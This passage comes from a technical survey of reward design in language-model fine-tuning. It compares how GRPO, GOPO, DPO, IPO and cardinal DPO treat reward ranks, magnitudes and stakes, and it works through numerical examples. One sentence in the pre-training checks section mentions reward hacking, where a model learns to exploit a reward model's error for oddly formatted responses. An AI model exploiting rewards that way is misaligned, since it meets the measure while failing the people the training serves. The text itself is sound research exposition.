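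If we replace every reward r in a group with a·r + b, where a > 0, the mean becomes a times the old mean plus b, and the standard deviation becomes a times the old one. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a, so the advantages stay the same. Since GRPO computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each prompt, a and b can differ between prompts. *VeriGate* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a variant that scores the individual steps of a response.

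GRPO responds to the relative sizes of reward gaps within a prompt and discards differences in scale between prompts. If the responses to one prompt have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the responses to another have rewards of 0, 100, 200 and 300, both sets get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Only the division causes this, and implementations differ in how they divide. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares the standard rule with dividing by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch and with not dividing at all. Both alternatives keep the second prompt's advantages 100 times as large as the first's. With the batch-wide rule, the top responses to the two prompts get advantages of about 0.014 and 1.38.

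GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards has an effect even when rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It changes h, the function of the success probability p that Davis and Recht studied. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives h as 2 arcsin √p for GRPO with large groups and as p for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. The slope of h for GRPO is 1/√(p(1−p)), so GRPO gives a small improvement on a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time about five times the weight of an equal improvement on a question at 50%.

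Dividing by the group's spread can also turn trivial differences into large advantages. Rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give the same advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 3, even if the hundredths are noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

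GRPO's KL penalty doesn't affect its invariance, because *DeepSeekMath* adds the penalty directly to the loss. Earlier methods often subtracted it from each response's reward, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Multiplying all raw rewards by 100 would make the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the reward in those methods, but wouldn't change its relative weight in GRPO.

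Two implementation details affect the test. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages depend on the convention for the standard deviation. The numbers above use a standard deviation that divides the sum of squares by G; dividing by G − 1 would shrink all of them by 13% and change no signs. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the invariance to scale slightly inexact and breaks it badly when the rewards are nearly equal.

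### Advantages from ranks: GOPO

*GOPO* keeps the rest of GRPO and replaces the advantage with

$$A_i = 2 - \big(\rho(i) - 1\big)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where ρ(i) is the rank of response i in its group, with 1 for the highest reward. The four responses get −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2 under both scorings. The formula contains the rewards only through their ranks, and no strictly increasing function changes a rank, so GOPO is invariant to all of them, separately for each prompt.

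When the rewards are equally spaced, as in the second scoring, GOPO's advantages are 1.49 times GRPO's for every response. GOPO thus always makes the update that GRPO would make if the rewards in every group were equally spaced, but with a larger step. It therefore always encourages a response in the upper half of its group, whether that response is nearly as good as the best one or far worse. Because of the larger step, a difference between the two methods' results could partly reflect step size. According to *GOPO*, the mean square of the sampling noise in its update is 4(G+1)/(3(G−1)) times GRPO's, or 2.2 times for a group of four.

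With only two responses in a group, GRPO's and GOPO's advantages differ only by a constant factor. The higher reward is always one standard deviation above the mean and the lower one is one below, so GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1 for any two different rewards, while GOPO's are 2 and −2. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardising a pair keeps only the sign of the reward difference. An engineer who tests GRPO only on pairs would therefore wrongly conclude that it ignores magnitudes at every group size. In larger groups, standardisation can also change where training settles, and the change doesn't grow or shrink steadily with group size. For one reward that includes a diversity bonus, the predicted end point moved by up to 0.19, and trained models with nine billion parameters landed within 0.01 of the prediction.

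### Training on comparisons: DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised optimum and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from reward differences, which are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Substituting the policy for the reward in that model gives the loss

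$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where y_w is the response that the person preferred and y_l the other one.

The DPO loss contains no reward to transform, so the test has to transform the rewards that govern people's choices. Suppose people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They then pick the fourth response over the third 99.97% of the time under the first scoring and 73% of the time under the second. With unlimited comparisons, DPO converges to the KL-penalised optimum for whichever rewards produced the labels, so it gives the fourth response 99.95% of the time under the first scoring and 64% under the second. Each label is ordinal, but DPO recovers magnitudes from how often the labels disagree. Training a reward model on comparisons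 works the same way, with r in place of the log-ratios.

The inference fails if the labels never disagree. If one response is preferred to another in a share p of labels, the loss for that pair is smallest when the reward gap is log(p/(1−p)). That gap is 1.4 for p = 80% and 4.6 for p = 99%, but no finite gap minimizes the loss for p = 100%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability for every positive β, so the KL penalty stops working.

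Small datasets make this likely even when people sometimes disagree. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time. In the first scoring, even 100 comparisons of every pair would leave the fourth response undefeated 95% of the time, and those labels could not show whether its reward was 10 or 20.

Training still ends with finite rewards, because engineers stop early or penalise large ones. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this helps to explain why a separate reward model can be more robust than DPO. The reward model underfits, so the gaps between its rewards stay moderate and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. But if the labels are noiseless, the size of those gaps depends on the training settings, and there is no reason to expect it to match what people care about.

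### Bounding the scale: IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place DPO in a family of objectives that maximise the average of Ψ(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison response and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 99.90% to 99.96% increases Ψ about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%.

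They propose Ψ(p) = p. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation or IPO, maximises

$$\Pr(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where μ is the policy that generated the comparison responses and the first term is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from μ. Since a probability never exceeds 1, unanimous labels do no special damage. For two equally likely responses with one always preferred and β = 1, IPO gives the better response 62% of the time, while DPO gives it 100%.

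Whether IPO is invariant depends on why people disagree. If choices are noiseless and μ is the reference policy, a response's chance of winning is its calibrated reward, so IPO is invariant because calibrated reward is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the randomness to which person is asked. IPO is also invariant on that account if each person chooses consistently. A designer could even transform each person's reward with a different increasing function, because nobody's choices would change.

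However, if a single person's choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, transforming the reward changes how often each response wins. In the example, the average chances of winning change from 0.22, 0.38, 0.53 and 0.87 under the first scoring to 0.23, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.77 under the second. With β = ¼, the probability of the fourth response falls from 69% to 54%. IPO then responds to magnitudes, but weakly, because no reward for the fourth response could raise its average chance of winning above 0.875.

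### What the feedback leaves undetermined

An objective that responds to magnitudes needs data that contain information about magnitudes. Skalse and colleagues prove, for various kinds of feedback, which transformations of a reward the feedback cannot distinguish, even with unlimited data. They study agents that collect rewards over a sequence of steps, and their results for total reward apply to a response with a single score.

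Noisy comparisons contain more information than noiseless ones. If the noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known strength, the comparisons determine the total reward up to an added constant. A person who never errs picks a reward of 10 over a reward of 2 as reliably as a reward of 3 over a reward of 2, so noiseless comparisons in general reveal only the order.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the result for noisy comparisons depends on the precise form of the noise. If people simply picked the better response 80% of the time regardless of the gap in reward, the choice frequencies would again reveal only the order of the rewards. If the strength of the noise is unknown, the scale of the rewards can't be recovered either, because doubling both the rewards and the noise produces identical data.

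Noiseless comparisons can also reveal more than an order. In some of the environments that Skalse and colleagues consider, comparing sequences determines the reward up to scale, because a sequence's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. For example, if someone prefers one step of type A to two steps of type B, then A is worth more than twice as much as B to them. This method doesn't work when a whole response gets a single score, because there are no sums to compare.

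These gaps in the feedback do no harm if the objective doesn't depend on the missing information. Rafailov and colleagues rely on this for the constant C(x) in designing DPO. Noiseless comparisons are also enough for the calibrated reward, but not for KL-penalised training on the raw reward.

Standard gambles fall between these cases. If a developer uses them to measure utilities separately for each prompt, the data do not determine the scale or additive constant for each prompt, but GRPO's advantages are invariant to both. In KL-penalised training, the developer would have to choose a scale for every prompt, and a single β cannot correct errors that differ between prompts.

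### Methods against transformations

The table shows whether each method's optimum or advantages change when a designer transforms the rewards and keeps β fixed. For DPO and IPO, the rewards are those that govern people's choices, and "noisy" labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO on noiseless labels has no finite optimum, so it has no row.

| Method | Add a constant for each prompt | Multiply all rewards by one positive factor | Multiply by a separate positive factor for each prompt | Apply any strictly increasing function |
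|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| KL-penalised training on the raw reward | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| KL-penalised training for the best of k responses (k > 1) | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| KL-penalised training on the calibrated or quantile reward | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| DPO, noisy labels | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| IPO, noisy labels | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
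| IPO, noiseless labels | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| GRPO without the division | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| GRPO, groups of three or more | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| GRPO, groups of two | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| GOPO | Same | Same | Same | Same |

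## Judging whether the reward model's magnitudes can be trusted

GRPO and KL-penalised training on the raw reward both respond to the size of reward gaps. That is useful only if a larger gap means a bigger difference in quality, which a learned reward doesn't guarantee.

Suppose 99% of people prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one. A reward model that fits these choices gives the two responses a reward gap of 4.6. Two other responses recommend different doses of a drug, and only one dose is safe. Most people can't tell which, so only 55% choose the safe one, and the reward gap is 0.2. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but the gap for the spelling mistake is 23 times the gap for the dose.

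### What a reward gap measures

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses reflects how often people choose one over the other. The best practical reason for training only on the order of rewards is that this frequency depends on how easily people notice the difference between the responses, as well as on how much the difference matters.

People often choose more consistently when the difference in quality is larger, so reward gaps carry some information about its size. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) draws on psychological research to assume that people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. But this assumption allows the chance of a correct choice to rise with the gap along any curve, while the Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic one.

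Reward models also have few comparisons per response to learn from. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where people vote on which of two language models answered better. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, and each model appeared in over 26,000 of them on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which can't show how often people would prefer it to the alternative. The reward model has to infer that frequency from the labels on similar responses.

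Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, provided the true probabilities are regular enough. But a small error in a probability can still produce a large error in the reward gap between two responses. Estimating 51% instead of 50% changes the gap by 0.04, while estimating 99% instead of 98% changes it by 0.7. The largest gaps, which influence training most, are therefore the least certain. They can also depend on when the engineer stops training the reward model, because if a pair has only one label, there is no opposing label to keep its gap from growing.

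### Whether a reward model needs only the right order

Sun and colleagues argue that none of this matters much, because a reward model only has to be order-consistent. For any two pairs of prompt and response, the learned reward r̂ should put them in the same order as the true reward r:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

The learned reward is then a strictly increasing function of the true one. The condition also covers responses to different prompts, so ranking responses correctly within each prompt is not enough to meet it.

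If only the order of the rewards matters, the reward model doesn't have to be a Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with simulated labels, the classifiers generally did better, although Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

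In these runs, each reward model picked the best of 500 responses. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so the experiment couldn't have detected any harm from wrong gaps between them. The argument is sound for best-of-n, but it doesn't apply to KL-penalised training, where two reward functions that rank responses the same way can produce very different policies.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make a more general argument about what preference data can support. They consider ways of scoring a policy against a fixed opponent and impose two conditions. If there is one prompt and each side always gives one response, the score must be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that people prefer the policy's response. If prompts or responses vary, the score must be an average weighted by how often each occurs. They prove that only one kind of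 score qualifies:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here y is the policy's response and y₀ the opponent's. With h(p) = p, this is the win rate.

The theorem is less favourable to ranks than it sounds, because it leaves h open. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and h is the log-odds, the score is the policy's average reward minus a constant, magnitudes included. The choice of h can also decide which policy is better. Suppose one policy's responses always win 75% of the time, while half of another's win 99% of the time and half win 45%. The first has the higher win rate, 75% against 72%. The second has the higher average log-odds, 2.2 against 1.1. Preference data alone can't settle which score to use. (The averaging condition also counts prompts by frequency, whatever their stakes.)

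Zhang and Ranganath tried three choices of h on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using two datasets and several penalty strengths. No choice consistently gave the highest win rate. How low the training loss had fallen predicted win rate much better than the choice of h did. So when one objective beats another in an experiment, it may be because it was easier to optimise.

### GOPO against GRPO

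*GOPO* directly compares ranks with magnitudes by training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using either advantages based on ranks or GRPO's advantages, which depend on magnitudes. Each step uses 128 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, and an existing reward model scores the responses. The three tasks are summarising posts, chatting and following instructions.

For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared responses from the two models after equal numbers of training steps. It picked a winner for each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won the most criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate, averaged over three sampling temperatures, which control how random the responses are.

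| Model | Task | Average over training | Lowest and highest | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Summaries | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1.7B | Chat | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.52 |
| 4B | Summaries | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4B | Chat | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.54 |
| 8B | Summaries | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.56 |
| 8B | Chat | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.57 |

The advantage is modest but appears for every model and both tasks. GOPO also raised the average reward on held-out prompts faster, matching GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. This took 250 of 500 steps for the smallest model on summaries, and 100 of 200 for the largest.

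For instruction following, a program checked whether responses obeyed rules such as a ban on commas. The 1.7B model trained with GOPO had a higher best score than the one trained with GRPO at every temperature, and reached it earlier.

### Better updates or bigger ones

*GOPO* attributes these gains to the reliability of the reward model's ranking of responses. But GOPO also takes larger steps than GRPO. With 8 responses per group, its root-mean-square advantage is 31% larger than GRPO's. Its policy's KL divergence from the reference policy also grows faster, as expected with larger steps.

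Some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale each update, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor. Even then, larger advantages make the KL penalty relatively weaker. Multiplying all advantages by 1.31 shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as cutting β by 24%.

The comparison doesn't correct for this. The 4B and 8B models train until GOPO uses up a fixed KL budget, and GRPO stops at the same step, when it has typically moved less far from the reference policy.

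Several of the paper's results suggest that GOPO speeds up training more than it steers it towards better responses. With GPT-5 as the judge, the earlier GOPO checkpoint that matched GRPO's best validation reward had a win rate of only 0.50 to 0.53 against the final GRPO model. If ranks steered training towards better responses, GOPO should win clearly at equal reward.

GRPO trails GOPO both on average reward and with the judge. The average-reward result is also odd, because that measure uses the magnitudes that GOPO discards. If misleading magnitudes were GRPO's main problem, GRPO should do well on average reward and badly with the judge.

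For the 4B model on summaries, GOPO's win rate falls from 0.57 over the first three checkpoints to 0.50 over the last three, which suggests that GRPO may be catching up. The 8B model shows no such decline on chat, so a head start may not fully explain GOPO's advantage.

A cleaner test would shrink GOPO's advantages until their mean square equals GRPO's, and tune the learning rate separately for each method. *GOPO* reports no such run, so its results can't separate the effect of rank order from that of step size.

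The win rate also can't show what training loses by ignoring magnitudes, and better-matched runs would not fix this. Suppose one model gives slightly better answers than another to 58 prompts out of 100, slightly worse answers to 40, and dangerous answers to 2. Its win rate is 58%. If each slight difference counts as 1 point and each dangerous answer as a loss of 50, the model is 82 points worse overall. GPT-5's majority vote has the same weakness within a single comparison, because a response can lose on correctness and still win the comparison on the other four criteria.

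### Ranks with the step size held equal

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. In the simplest version of its method, RLRR, the worst response in a group gets a reward of 0, the best gets 1, and the others are equally spaced in between. GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a mean square of 1 whether they come from ranks or raw rewards, which removes the difference in size that complicates the comparison in *GOPO*.

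In a test on a writing benchmark with a 1.7B Qwen3 model, switching from raw rewards to ranks raised the overall score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. A separate model scored the writing. This is the best evidence here that ranks help in themselves, but the gains are small and the reported scores have no error bars.

A better ordering seems to matter more. When Niu and colleagues replaced the scalar reward models with one that compares four responses at once, the score rose to 81.3. The new reward model also had different training data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from judging responses together.

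*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of seeing candidates together by using the same judge for separate scoring and for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs of translations correctly when it scored each translation separately, and 70% when it saw the candidates together. On a set of difficult idioms and slang, its accuracy rose from 51% to 89%. Separate scoring also tended to give several translations the same top score, which gives neither GRPO nor a ranking method any signal for choosing between them. A designer who distrusts a reward model's magnitudes therefore shouldn't assume that its ordering is reliable.

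A ranking method can also gain by creating a training signal where GRPO has none. In RLRR's mathematics experiments, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same mark. In one experiment, GRPO averaged 36.3% across four benchmarks and RLRR 38.0%. A version that placed correct answers above incorrect ones but otherwise ordered them at random reached 37.5%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on information about which of two correct answers was better. With 16 responses per group instead of 8, GRPO and RLRR tied at 55.4% across eight benchmarks.

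The same experiments suggest that keeping reward magnitudes helps when a program can verify the gap between right and wrong answers. Niu and colleagues' hybrid version gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus of less than 0.1 that depends on rank. This keeps a gap of at least 0.9 between right and wrong, whereas the purely rank-based version spaces all eight responses equally. As their algorithm is written, both versions use the same order, with correct answers first. On logic puzzles, the hybrid scored 24.8% and the rank-based version 18.8% with a 1.5B model, and 64.8% and 61.9% with an 8B model. On mathematics, the two were level at the smaller size, and the hybrid led by 1.8 points at the larger.

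*LamPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the reward gaps. For each response, the method adds up the reward differences from the other responses in the group, giving more weight to a comparison when the model already considers the response more likely than its rival. With equal weights, the sum would be proportional to the response's distance from the group mean, as in GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. LamPO beat GRPO by 1.5 to 2.2 points on average across four reasoning benchmarks, although it also used a bonus for overlap with reference solutions. Yuan and colleagues warn that using reward gaps may amplify errors when the reward model is noisy or subjective.

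### Why the same order can teach at different speeds

Magnitudes can matter even when the order is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is half the average squared reward gap between two responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose the policy usually gives one of three responses, each equally often, and very rarely gives a fourth, better one. One reward model scores the four responses 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The order and range of the scores are the same in both models, but the variance among the three common responses is 16 times higher in the first.

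Low variance means that the average reward barely changes when the policy shifts between its usual responses, so training gets little guidance. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth.

To test this, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8B policy for six epochs. One training reward was a compressed copy of the true reward, which kept every response in the same order but reduced the gaps between their scores, lowering the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 but correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses.

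The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the inaccurate models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and could fall. Across all the rewards, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

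Scale doesn't explain the result, because Razin and colleagues normalised the rewards, and multiplying them didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments. The result shows that a reward model needs more than order consistency, at least for this kind of training. For best-of-n, though, Razin and colleagues confirm that a reward model with a perfect order is always optimal.

Razin and colleagues' experiment is an argument for controlling how widely the training signal spreads, not for trusting the reward model's magnitudes. Training on the true reward, which had the right magnitudes, was slower at first than training on some rewards with the wrong ones. A rank-based method controls the spread automatically. It would also remove the difference between the true reward and its compressed copy, since both would produce identical advantages.

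But ranking gives responses different advantages even when they are equally good. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight are equally good and one is bad, and the reward model's scores for the seven differ only by a little noise. GRPO gives each good response an advantage of about 0.4 and the bad one −2.6. GOPO ignores how close the seven scores are and spaces all eight advantages equally from −2 to 2, so three of the good responses get negative advantages.

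### What to check before training

A designer can first test whether the choice between raw rewards and ranks matters. This involves sampling a group of responses to each of a few hundred prompts, computing the advantages both ways, and correlating the two sets within each group. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give a correlation of 1, and rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 10 give 0.88. If the correlation is close to 1 in most groups, the two methods will make similar updates once their step sizes match.

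The groups with the lowest correlations are the most useful to read. If an outlying reward belongs to a response that is much better or worse than the rest, using ranks would discard useful information. If it belongs to an ordinary response with unusual formatting, the magnitude is an error that the model could learn to exploit during training, which researchers call reward hacking.

Next, the designer can score the same responses with a second reward model, ideally one trained on different comparisons. Raw gaps aren't comparable between reward models with different scales. The position of a middle response between a worse and a better one is comparable, because positive affine transformations don't change it:

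$$\frac{r_{\text{middle}}-r_{\text{worst}}}{r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{worst}}}$$

If one reward model puts the middle response at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, they agree on the order but disagree about where the middle response sits between the worst and the best. Frequent disagreement about position is a reason to use ranks. If the models often disagree about the order too, the reward model needs work before either method is safe to use. Agreement on both is encouraging but not conclusive, because two reward models can share a bias. The designer can also compare these positions with standard gambles on a few dozen prompts, since a standard gamble measures the middle response's position on the designer's own utility scale.

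Repeated labels for the same pairs test the Bradley–Terry scale. Zhang and Ranganath note that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they prefer A to C 78% of the time. If the observed shares are far from such predictions, the logistic curve is wrong for these responses.

The test works best on close pairs. With twenty labels, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.5 when people prefer one response 75% of the time, but about 1.0 when they prefer it 95% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that two random responses to the same prompt usually differ little in quality, so close pairs are easy to find. Some of the repeat labels should come from the same person. If individuals always repeat their choices but differ from each other, a 75% share measures how many people hold a preference, not how strongly they hold it.

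A reward model that scored perfectly on these tests would still give the drug dose too little weight. Pharmacists would choose the safe dose almost every time, so replacing the original labellers with pharmacists might raise its reward gap from 0.2 to 4.6, but that is only equal to the gap for the spelling mistake. To learn that the dose matters more, the designer has to ask people more than which response is better, such as how much they would pay to get the better one.

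## Weighing prompts with different stakes

Stakes matter in training because all prompts share one network, so improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts by following 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these may not be real conflicts, since the loss on a mislabelled comparison should rise as the model improves. Developers who stop training at a fixed KL budget create a further conflict, because a large change to the model's behavior on one prompt leaves less of the budget for the others.

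### Why orderings cannot settle the trade-off

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and its rival has slightly better style on the other two, so the rival wins two of the three comparisons. But if correcting the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the accurate model is ahead by 100 to 0.4. It would take 500 stylistic improvements to equal one such correction, so the accurate model is the better choice as long as such medical prompts make up more than about 0.2% of use.

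The impossibility theorem generalises this example. In the proof, two models differ on only two prompts, with the first model better on the first prompt and the second model better on the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the second prompt and prefers the second model. Because their labels are identical, any algorithm that uses only the labels and the two available models must return the same model to both developers, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

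More comparisons can't help, because the developers would agree on those too. Standard gambles within each prompt can't help either, because they don't measure how much each prompt counts.

A companion result shows exactly what is missing. Under the four axioms, a developer ranks models by a sum over prompts of expected reward. Two rewards, r and r′, represent the same ranking of models if and only if

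$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The constant b may differ between prompts, but the factor a must be the same for all of them. A designer who has measured utilities separately on each prompt therefore needs one more number per prompt to put the utilities on a common scale.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum get the common scale by asking labellers to choose the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Their dataset has over 25,000 pairs of responses, drawn from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Labellers reported that naming an amount made each comparison only 6–10% slower. One labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34, and getting a slightly more formal account of the nuclear family at 0.13.

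The reward model then learns to predict the payments. If w is the payment for moving from response y to response y′, training minimises

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal DPO (CDPO) trains the policy directly, as DPO does, by replacing the reward with β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. They prove that, with enough data, maximising the average learned reward always finds the developer's preferred model if payments equal differences in utility.

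The paper's most direct test uses two models that differ on three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge which model is better overall. Training adjusts only θ, the weight on the first model in a mixture of the two, starting from one half. If each model gives one fixed response to each prompt, the log-ratio gap on all three prompts is log(θ/(1−θ)). DPO then favours whichever model won more prompts, while CDPO favours the one with the larger total payment. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up payments predicts the labeller's overall choice better than counting wins.

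CDPO picked the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and the figures imply that the labeller was indifferent in 12 of those. In the other 36, payments gave the right answer 32 times and counting wins did 4 times. However, the labellers who named the payments also judged the models, so the result mainly shows that their answers were consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may make the result look stronger than it is.

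A second experiment replaced people with a reward model whose scores served as the truth. DPO learned from the sign of each difference in score, and CDPO learned from the difference itself. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. CDPO improved the true reward by 50% more than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences. The experiment shows how valuable perfect magnitudes would be, since CDPO's labels contained no errors and used the same scale as the final evaluation.

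The third experiment trained the same Mistral model on the payments that people had named.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the labeller's preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
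| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but it does better on the important ones and worse on style. The scores are low, though, with several close to the 50% expected from chance, and both models lose almost every comparison with GPT-4. Changing β also affects the results far more than changing the method. CDPO's payment-weighted score is 75.6% at β = 0.01 and 28.2% at β = 0.25, while DPO's is 47.2% and 22.8%. CDPO leads at each setting, but its lead varies between 4 and 28 points depending on β, which has nothing to do with stakes.

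### What a stated payment measures

The payments in these experiments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. If people overstate every payment by the same factor, the ranking of models doesn't change, but overstating small payments more than large ones would distort the comparison.

A harder problem is the assumption that utility is linear in money, so that the tenth dollar someone gives up is as painful to lose as the thousandth. Suppose someone has $10,000 and values money logarithmically. If they would pay $10 for one improvement and $9,000 for another, the second payment is 900 times the first, but the utility they give up is about 2,300 times as large. Payments therefore understate the highest stakes. This person also can't offer more than $10,000, even for an answer that would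 save their life.

Differences in wealth raise a similar problem between labellers, because a rich person may offer more for a trivial improvement than a poor person offers for an important one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying the reward by a constant changes nothing. But their own result allows only one constant for all prompts. Each training pair had a single labeller, so dividing by five different numbers rescales five sets of prompts differently. This does little damage if every labeller gets a similar mix of prompts. If one labeller saw only medical questions and another only poems, the division would make an average poem count as much as an average medical question. (Whether one labeller's payments should count as much as another's is a separate question, about people rather than prompts.)

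A payment also reflects what the labeller knows. Someone who can't tell which dose of a drug is safe will offer little for either answer. The five labellers were undergraduates and freelancers, and they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set. Payments for medical answers should come from people who can recognise the errors. Even experts may leave out harm to people other than the user unless they are told to include it.

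### Graded labels and margins

Many developers already ask labellers to choose the better response and then grade how much better it is, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". These grades fall between a bare comparison and a payment. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to train a reward model on them, all of which modify the Bradley–Terry loss.

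Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the reward gap before computing the loss, using margins of up to 3 for the top grade and 0 for the bottom one. With a margin of 3, a top-grade pair needs a gap 3 units wider than a bottom-grade pair to reach the same loss, so the margin directly affects the size of the learned gaps.

HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade. This changes the gaps much less. If 80% of labels favour one response and every label has the same grade, the best-fitting gap is log 4, or 1.4, whatever the multiplier. The gap changes only if the two sides use different grades. If the 80% say "significantly better" and the 20% say "slightly better", it becomes log 12, or 2.5. The multiplier mainly makes the network prioritise pairs with higher grades when it can't fit them all.

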